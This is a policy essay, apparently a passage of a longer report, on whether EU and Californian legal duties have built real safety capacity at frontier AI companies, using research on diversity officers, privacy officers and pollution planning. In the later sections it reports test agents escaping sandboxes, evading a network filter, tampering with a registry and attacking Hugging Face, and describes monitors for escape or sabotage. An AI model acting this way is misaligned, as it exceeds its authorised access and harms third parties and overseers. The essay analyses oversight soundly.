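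The opposing evidence also begins with privacy. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies whom their peers had identified as leaders. The officers' influence had grown even though American privacy law looked weak and incomplete on paper. They linked this growth to broad legal duties and active regulators, especially the Federal Trade Commission.

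Broad duties might help an expert because complying with them takes judgment. A junior employee can follow a rule that specifies which form to file. But if a rule prohibits unfair treatment of customers, and a regulator decides case by case what is unfair, the company needs somebody senior who can predict the regulator's view before it launches a product.

Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, and told Solove that they had also interviewed engineers and regulators. The resulting book, *Privacy on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2024), came out in 2015 and was later reissued in paperback. According to the publisher's summary, corporate practices were strongest in Germany and the United States, where the law was more ambiguous, while companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, leaned towards compliance processes.

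Some of the conflict with Waldman comes from whom each study interviewed. Privacy officers whom their peers admire probably work at better companies than average, and they may overestimate their own influence. Waldman spoke to engineers and software vendors, who see how much of a policy reaches the product. A company can have an impressive senior privacy officer while staff further down treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise. The five countries also differ in many ways besides the wording of their privacy laws.

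Edelman and Waldman blame vague law for symbolic compliance, yet Bamberger and Mulligan found the best practices under it. The difference may depend on who corrects a company's reading of the law. A company can choose the least demanding reading if judges accept whatever structures it sets up, but if an active regulator might reject that reading, the company has a reason to hire someone good and listen to her. For AI safety staff, the word "appropriate" in the Code of Practice could therefore be useful while the AI Office questions how companies interpret it, and nearly worthless if the office stops. The same word in a company's own Californian framework gives them less leverage, since no state agency reviews in advance what the company means by it.

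### Does it help to put someone in charge?

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) provides the best numbers on this question. It examines which diversity programmes led employers to appoint more women and black people as managers. Federal law requires larger private employers to report the make-up of their workforce every year. The researchers obtained these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and asked each workplace when it had adopted any of seven kinds of programme. They compared each workplace with itself before and after adoption, allowing for national trends and for changes in factors such as size and the local labour market. This keeps programmes from looking effective just because workplaces that had always been fairer adopted them.

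The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after a workplace adopted a programme or faced outside enforcement. The enforcement percentages are converted from the study's published coefficients.

| Programme or event | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
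| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Federal compliance review | +8% | No clear change | +8% |
| Discrimination lawsuit | +15% | +4% | +3% |

Plans, committees and full-time staff, which all make somebody responsible for progress, did better overall than training managers or rating them. Training helped white women more, and mentoring helped black women more, in workplaces that had also made somebody responsible than in those that had not. The absolute gains were small. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women rose from 1.4% of managers to an estimated 1.8%.

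Dobbin and Kalev later used interviews to explore why this works. One reason is what they call "evaluation apprehension", a manager's expectation that somebody will review their hiring decisions. An AI executive who wonders whether a regulator will ever read an evaluator's email is in a similar position, except that the manager's reviewer works at the same company. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, Kalev and Dobbin reached similar conclusions using data from more than 800 firms over three decades. Task forces were highly effective, and policies that existed mainly on paper often backfired. This supports the earlier result but isn't an independent replication, because the same researchers produced both.

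Some older studies suggest otherwise. Kalev and colleagues cite a study of 89 Californian state agencies, where those with affirmative action programmes were slower to integrate men and women across jobs, though they had started out more integrated. Another study found that equal opportunity departments increased diversity only by expanding recruitment. Kalev and colleagues accounted for recruitment programmes separately and still found that full-time staff made a difference.

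Having a lawyer on staff was a poor substitute. After a workplace hired an in-house attorney, the odds rose by about 13% for white women, fell by about 4% for black women and did not clearly change for black men. An AI company that puts only its legal department in charge of the Code might see similarly uneven results.

The study has limits that matter for safety staff. Its data group nearly all managers together, so it can't show whether anyone reached the executive ranks. It also relies on personnel managers to remember or look up when programmes began. A more serious problem is that employers often chose these programmes. By 2002 only 11% of the workplaces had full-time diversity staff. A new chief executive who cared about the issue might have hired such staff and also promoted more women herself, and comparing a workplace with its own past can't separate her effect from that of the staff.

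Federal contractors had to have an affirmative action plan during the years of the study, so the plans are closer to what a careless company would face. Contractors also had to put an official with authority, resources and access to top management in charge, much like the Code's assigned responsibilities. Plans had smaller effects than committees or full-time staff, and 7% of the contractors in the sample never had a plan. This suggests that a company may get less out of appointing someone if it does so only because it has to.

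Compliance reviews and lawsuits are more encouraging, since a company can't decline them. Both were followed by gains, even after the researchers allowed for the programmes a workplace already had. Earlier research summarised by Kalev and colleagues also suggests that enforcement matters. Black employment grew faster at federal contractors than at other firms between 1966 and 1980, but the difference shrank from the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration was deregulating. Contractors still had their duties then, but they seem to have had less to fear from neglecting them.

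### Plans to reduce pollution

Of these laws, the pollution-planning laws of 14 American states look most like SB 53. They required industrial plants that used toxic chemicals to study their production processes and write plans for reducing the risk. Each plant set its own goals and chose its own methods, an approach regulators call management-based regulation. One possible concern is that plants would write plans but change little else.

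Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested this by comparing plants in the 14 states with plants elsewhere, and found that plants with a planning duty reduced their toxic releases more. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper from Brandeis University, used differences in when states started their programmes and reached a broadly similar conclusion. Its abstract reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution, and a significant effect from a 1990 federal law on pollution prevention.

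Both studies depend on figures that the plants reported themselves. The Brandeis paper points out that closer monitoring could make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that has been underestimating its releases may report more pollution after it starts measuring properly, even if its actual releases are falling. Some of the apparent improvement could likewise come from better record-keeping rather than less pollution.

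The law professor Jodi Short and the management researcher Michael Toffel asked a related question in 2010, about American plants that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them heavily, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were less likely to keep it. (A plant that volunteers without a threat is probably more willing to begin with, so the result doesn't show that threats are harmful.)

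That last finding suggests that a self-written safety plan may not do the most good at the most careless companies. A careless company has more room to improve, but if it resembles the plants with poor records, it is also less likely to do what it promised unless someone inspects it.

Planning may also work better for chemicals than for AI, because a plant has paid for the solvent it loses into the air. When the law makes its engineers look for waste, some of what they find will save money, and managers may welcome the search. An AI company that looks hard for dangerous capabilities mostly finds reasons to spend more and launch later. Work on security or on models that ignore instructions may be an exception, since customers also want those problems fixed.

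### Responsible people and outside inspectors at AI companies

Putting a named person in charge is the easiest of these measures to copy, because it costs little, it doesn't need a mature science of testing, and a law can require it. But a powerless office looks much like a powerful one on an organisation chart, and many of the employers Edelman studied had powerless ones. An affirmative action officer could review every department's figures each year and take them to senior management. A head of AI safety would need comparable powers, such as access to every test result and a regular meeting with the chief executive, for the comparison with the diversity staff Kalev studied to be fair.

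European privacy law shows how a legislature could protect safety staff. The General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer who reports to the highest level of management, and forbids them to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. None of the American frontier AI laws creates a similar post, and the Code names jobs but does not give the people in them this protection.

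Outside inspection carries over less easily to AI. A federal reviewer could count a company's black managers, and a pollution inspector can take a sample from a pipe. To find out whether a safeguard works, an AI inspector has to attack it skillfully, on the right version of the model, for long enough to learn something. An inspector without the skill or access can still check that the company held its meetings and dated its forms. Haddon-Cave and Cullen criticized this sort of audit, and the yearly audit in Illinois may turn out the same way.

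Instead of repeating every test, an inspector could pick three from a model report and ask the company to rerun them in front of her. That would give evaluators a reason to insist on enough time for the initial testing. A manager would find it harder to refuse them, because failing to reproduce a result in front of a regulator would embarrass him more than the people who had warned about it. The company would need to keep the test code and the version of the model it tested, and some safety teams would welcome having these for their own work.

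### Counting results when disasters are rare

Much of the older success was possible because results could be measured. Kalev and colleagues summarise a study of 3,091 federal contractors by the economist Jonathan Leonard, who found that employers' hiring goals had positive effects even though virtually no employer met them. The goals were far too optimistic, but everybody could see every year how far each company was from meeting them.

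No one can measure catastrophes prevented in this way. Suppose six frontier developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a law halves it. Over ten years, the chance that nothing happens is about 55% without the law and 74% with it. The most likely result is the same in both cases, so even a very good law might leave no trace in the record. A useless one could look like a success for a decade, much as the Nimrod looked safe for 30 years. (The figures are invented, and the calculation treats each company and year as independent.)

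In the meantime, companies can record other things, such as how many days evaluators had with a model, how quickly somebody read each alert, and how many times an agent escaped its test environment. If OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, as California alleges, escapes are common enough to be informative. But counting them raises the same problem as counting toxic releases. A company that buys a better monitor will probably report more escapes the next year, and one that monitors nothing will report none. An official who ranked developers by these counts would reward the company that doesn't monitor.

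Test scores are even harder to use. An evaluator with two days may fail to draw out an ability that she would have found in twenty, so a low score can reflect her deadline more than the model. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test. A safety team should therefore be wary of asking for a single number to measure its success, because the company may find a way to raise the number without improving safety. Days of access and speed of response are less interesting measures, but they are hard to fake, and the team needs both anyway.

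Plitmann raises another difficulty in the title of a review essay on this research, *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?* A company may sincerely obey a law and still change little if the law's standard is symbolic. Under SB 53, a developer could have an honest safety lead, complete logs and a clean audit and still change little, because the statute lets it choose what to promise.

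### What the penalties should be for

Enforcement mattered in nearly all of this research, but the older penalties applied to things that companies found hard to hide, such as the number of women among their managers. A dangerous AI capability, however, may be visible only to the people who test for it. Penalizing a company for finding one would add to the pressure on test results that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

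Penalties for missing tests, deleted logs and late reports would help evaluators more than penalties for bad results. An executive would then take a legal risk by cutting a test from 20 days to six, and an evaluator could find something alarming on the nineteenth day without creating a legal risk.

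## What has changed at AI companies since the duties began

The studies of employers and chemical plants compared organisations before and after a duty began. A similar comparison is now possible for AI companies, though it covers a short period and only a handful of firms. The EU's duties began on 2 August 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Since then the leading developers have rewritten documents, moved some resources and made several unusual decisions about their models. One kind of change is weak evidence of the others, because a company can rewrite its framework without hiring anyone, and can shelve a model for reasons that aren't in its framework.

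### Many revisions, no newcomers

Companies were publishing frameworks well before any law required it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the practice to September 2023 and lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, found public frameworks at five of the nine companies it graded, and all five were already on METR's list. So the laws had not yet led any of these nine companies to publish a first framework, though they may have prompted revisions and second documents.

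The table shows the six American and European companies in the index.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Latest public framework by 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B− | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
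| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | C | C | C | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | D | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| Mistral | Yes | Not graded | F | F | None |
| Meta | No | D | D+ | C− | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |

Meta is the only company here whose overall grade rose, and the only one that refused to sign the Code. That doesn't mean signing does harm, since the decline wasn't limited to signatories. Grades also fell at Z.ai and DeepSeek, two of the three Chinese companies in the index. OpenAI's drop is very small, since it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

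The overall grade is also an imprecise measure of what has changed since the duties began. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their marks. The areas include harm from chatbots and military use of AI, which have little to do with these laws. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators on such harms and one reviewer. The institute relies mostly on public documents and a voluntary survey. xAI did not answer the latest survey, the first time it had failed to do so since the first edition.

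Public documents may give an incomplete picture of European compliance. Mistral received an F, but the Code doesn't require signatories to publish their full frameworks, so Mistral could have one that outsiders haven't seen. It may also have no duty to write a framework, if none of its models is capable enough to require one.

### Where the law shows in the text

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework appears to take its thresholds for systemic risk from SB 53. As quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the framework counts more than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage, as a systemic risk, and SB 53 uses the same figures. Anthropic explains that its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for something much worse, such as a threat to human existence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets a higher bar, with thousands of deaths or grave injuries,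 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic probably would not have chosen 50 deaths if no statute had used that figure.

This could be of some use to safety staff, because an evaluator who finds that a model might help someone kill 200 people no longer has to argue that the model endangers civilisation before the company's formal process applies. But the document mainly covers models that Anthropic releases, and leaves some internal uses to separate procedures that the company was still developing.

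The second sign of the duties' influence is which risks companies assess. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code of Practice tells signatories to assess, and the American laws don't mention it. Google signed the Code, and its updated framework covers manipulation, along with misalignment and internal use. Meta didn't sign, and the institute's reviewers found that it had carried out more evaluations than before but had left out manipulation. We would expect this difference if the Code had an effect, but two companies are a small sample, and Google may have had its own reasons to study manipulation.

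Meta's improvement fits the hopeful view that legal duties have the most effect where leaders are reluctant. A policy record from the Future of Life Institute shows that Meta lobbied to limit the AI Act's safety rules, opposed SB 1047, and fought the RAISE Act through industry groups. It took no public position on SB 53. Three months after SB 53 took effect, Meta published a longer framework that covers loss of control and describes how it models threats.

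Meta's new framework is also consistent with an ordinary product launch. Meta dated it 7 April 2026 and, according to Axios, released Muse Spark, its new flagship model, the next day. A company may want a new safety document to defend a new model even without a legal duty to write one. Meta also can't serve as a control group, because the AI Act and SB 53 bind it even though it didn't sign the Code. It avoided only the Code's more detailed requirements, and it may have copied some of those from its competitors.

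### Are the new frameworks any better?

The most detailed baseline is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found across all twelve would have scored 54%.

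The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices added up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies can improve governance without a breakthrough in testing, so this gap is probably the easiest to close. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. The EU's duties had applied for four months by then, and several of these companies had signed the Code, whose safe harbour describes both roles. They may have described these roles to the AI Office in private, but they had published almost nothing about them that a safety lead could quote.

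Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or whether the company kept it. They concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable. Phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

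Half a year later, some of the same faults remained, including at xAI. In December 2025, the company had set numerical thresholds but had not specified what it would do if a model crossed them, according to *FLI AI安全指数*, a Chinese repost of the Future of Life Institute's findings. In July 2026, the reviewers still found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Since January, SB 53 had required xAI to describe such procedures, but the company had not revised the document containing its thresholds since August 2025.

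At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They recommended an executive risk officer, which most frameworks had lacked in December, and an independent audit. (The institute took its framework indicators, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, so the two assessments agree partly because they look at the same things.)

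Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, according to the institute's reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement for it. The laws didn't cause all of this, since OpenAI made its change in April 2025, before any of the duties applied. But the duties didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026, and SB 53 would at most have required a public explanation.

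The frameworks of mid-2026 therefore covered more kinds of risk than those of mid-2025 but, in places, promised less about what the company would do. This makes it easier for a safety team to justify running a test, but leaves it with less to hold the company to when the result is bad.

SB 53 also requires companies to follow the frameworks they wrote. When the institute asked in spring 2026 how far they had implemented them, Google DeepMind said it had done so fully, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially done so, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. The institute couldn't check any of these answers, though OpenAI's may be the most believable because it is the least flattering.

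### How many people work on safety?

Staff numbers would be a better sign of capacity than any document, but reliable ones are scarce. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an item on a news-curation site, reports that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety. The figure comes from a column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, who did not disclose how she counted.

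The count also lacks a definition of a safety job, so an interpretability researcher, a content moderator and a policy adviser might all be included or all be left out. Mentat also repeats reports that OpenAI had roughly 200 safety staff and xAI two or three. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. That seems low for Anthropic alone, which says it began as a safety research lab and names at least four safety teams.

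Olson made no matching count for early 2025, so even a perfect count would not show whether anything had changed. Percentages can also mislead. Mentat notes that OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce within the year. If it did so while its safety staff grew from 200 to 300, the safety team would be 50% larger but make up a smaller share of the company.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical safety staff they employed. Only Z.ai gave a number, more than ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed the names of their teams. Neither the survey nor Olson's count separates people hired to test models from people hired to write reports for regulators, so a rise in either figure wouldn't necessarily mean that companies had more people testing models.

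xAI is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the Code builds teams. The company signed a commitment to give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate resources. About a year later, the institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. They could have missed one, since xAI didn't answer the survey. But if two or three people really were doing the work, it is difficult to see how they could have carried out the evaluations in the Code, let alone argued with anyone about a launch date.

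### Time and access for outside testers

The survey has better information on outside testing. It includes two companies' answers on the longest period that any external evaluator had continuous access to a model before release. Both chose "more than two weeks" when they could have chosen more than three or more than five, so the longest access was between two and three weeks. The Code's example of enough time is 20 business days, or four weeks.

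This doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and include some work that doesn't need the model. But the figure is the longest access that either company gave, so most of their evaluators presumably had less. An internal team that got ten days could use the figure as a comparison, though it is a modest standard.

Meta gave testers deeper access to its model than Google DeepMind, a signatory of the Code, did. Google DeepMind gave its testers a model with the outer safety filters switched off. Meta and OpenAI provided a version without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is closer to what the Code describes. Meta also named eight outside organisations that had worked on its model, including Apollo Research on deception and Irregular on cyberattacks.

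The independence of outside evaluators remains a weak point. OpenAI listed the American and British government testing bodies and METR as having no financial or governance ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It listed Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. The Code asks for financially independent evaluators, and by OpenAI's own answers only three of these six clearly met every condition on the list. Somebody has to pay for the work, and this doesn't make the other three evaluators' findings wrong.

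OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing its model only after broad internal use had begun. The institute's reviewers concluded that this period went "largely unassessed" and advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins. The institute published this in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

OpenAI had added some internal monitoring capacity. In February it was checking internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact. By spring it told the institute that a fast monitoring system, itself built on a frontier model, reviewed its internal coding agents' full conversations, reasoning and actions, and raised alerts. This is the sort of tool that safety staff ask for. OpenAI's stated reasons were its models' growing cyber capability and the risk that a model might escape or sabotage research. It didn't mention SB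 53, although the law had just begun to require a published approach to that risk. The system covered "standard" coding agents, which may not have included agents in a hacking test with their safeguards turned off.

### Three pauses, a shelved model and 150 engineers

Several decisions in 2026 delayed companies' work, which makes them better evidence of a change in priorities than any framework. In the first, announced on 18 August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks for models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, also stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's stated reasons included the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which is a voluntary company policy.

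In September it went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The two accounts differ on which incident led to the pause.

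A few days later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Of all these decisions, this one looks most like leverage for safety staff, because a test result apparently changed a release date. But it may not have been leverage in the strict sense, since an executive who had just lived through the Hugging Face attack might have shelved the model without any argument. There was also a commercial reason to shelve it, because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

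Anthropic made a similar move in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had admitted that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The timing suggests that the incidents prompted the pause, and neither SB 53 nor the Code specifically requires companies to pause training environments.

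Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers in 2026, equal to 40% of all the safety staff in Olson's count, may be a bigger change than a pause, because a pause is temporary. Its value depends on what the engineers now do and whether they stay. An engineer who builds monitors for two years and can get a dangerous run stopped strengthens the safety team, while one who spends a month repairing a test server and then returns to product work fixes a problem but adds little lasting capacity. The headcount alone doesn't show which kind of work the engineers are doing, or whether an incident, a legal duty or a business plan led to the transfer.

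The reported reasons for the pauses and the shelved release are incidents, test results and a company threshold, not a legal duty.

### Serious failures happened anyway

The strongest evidence against the laws is that the worst containment failures on record happened while the laws applied. OpenAI's agents tampered with a software registry in May, breached an Australian health portal in June and attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's incidents began in April. Both companies had signed the Code, published frameworks for SB 53 and ranked near the top of the institute's list. Any safety capacity the duties had built by the summer of 2026 wasn't enough to keep test agents inside their test environments.

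Defenders of the laws can reply that nobody had enforced them. The Commission could not fine a model developer until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and California had brought no public case under SB 53. Defenders can add that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and that requiring a company to describe its test environment can't be expected to make that environment secure. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

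This is a reasonable defence of SB 53 but a weaker one of the Code, because the Code requires signatories to assess loss of control and adopt real safeguards. Part of the problem is that it is unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. If duties do little until someone enforces them, then fear of penalties had less influence on the frameworks that companies rewrote before August 2026 than the timing suggests.

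Incidents can also rise while safety improves. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tests in one year and agents escape in 1% of them, or 100 times. The next year its safety team halves the escape rate, but the company runs 30,000 tests, so escapes rise to 150. The companies haven't published how many tests they ran, so it isn't clear whether anything like this happened. A better sandbox could also have a higher escape rate than the old one if the agents tested in it are more capable.

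None of these replies shows that the duties helped. They show that the failures don't settle whether the duties did.

### How much credit the law deserves

A change that follows a law wasn't necessarily caused by it. OpenAI's August pause came 16 days after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers and about four weeks after the company revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The incident is the more likely cause of the pause, but the timing is consistent with either.

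A change is better evidence of the law's influence if it matches something unique to the law. Anthropic's figure of 50 deaths does, as does the appearance of separate compliance documents around the time SB 53 took effect. Google's coverage of manipulation might. A decision to stop training doesn't, because no duty specifically required it and a frightened executive would have done the same.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. CSIS found that the state laws mirrored existing practice, so when a company's framework resembles a statute, the statute may have been modeled on the framework. Stelling and colleagues' baseline helps a little, since a feature that was missing in December 2025 and common by the end of 2026 can't have been standard practice before the laws. An executive risk officer would be a good feature to look for in the next edition.

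A company's stated reasons may leave out legal pressure, since a chief executive would rather attribute a pause in training to the company's commitment to safety than to its general counsel's concerns about California law. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the AI Office had already sent its first questions, and California's attorney general served a subpoena at about the same time. Either could have influenced the decision without appearing in a press report, though it is also possible that nobody involved mentioned them. The law's part in these decisions is unproven, but it can't be ruled out.

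There is therefore good evidence that the laws changed some documents, but very little that they increased the number of safety staff or the time those staff get. The 2026 decisions look mainly like responses to incidents, and the companies' legal duties may have made those responses somewhat easier to demand.

### What outsiders would need to see

Published frameworks, grades and headcounts don't show whether a manager approved a request that he would have refused in 2024. That information is in calendars, budgets and email. The table lists internal facts that would help show whether companies have added capacity or only paperwork.

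| Internal fact | What would point to capacity | What would point to paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Days that evaluators had with the final version of a model | The number rose after August 2025 and held when a launch was late | The count includes weeks with an early, unfinished version |
| Requests from safety staff, with the answers | Managers now grant requests they used to refuse | Managers refuse as often and document it better |
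| How safety staff spend their hours | New writers and lawyers prepare the reports | Evaluators prepare the reports and run fewer tests |
| Launch dates before and after each evaluation | Some dates moved after a bad result | Results arrive after the company has fixed the date, and it never moves |
| What happens to an alert at night | Someone reads it quickly and can stop the run | The system stores it for the next quarterly summary |

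Some outsiders may eventually see part of what has changed. The Code's model report has to describe the resources that evaluators received, so the AI Office could compare one release with the next. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their practices since their incidents. An honest answer would describe the effect of the incidents rather than the effect of the Act.

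The Illinois audits could make more information public. According to METR, the auditor must explain any material departure from the framework and the reasons for it, and must assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. A sentence such as "the company shortened the required test because of the launch date" would reveal more about safety staff's position than another grade would. The requirement begins in January 2028, and the first audits are due after that.

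By then it may be too late for a proper comparison, because a company that had no duty to record its refusals in 2024 probably didn't record them. Safety teams can still reconstruct some of that record from old release schedules and messages. Keeping a dated list of what the team asked for, what it got and who decided would take an hour a month, and the team could use it to see whether the company's answers change once regulators begin to impose penalties.
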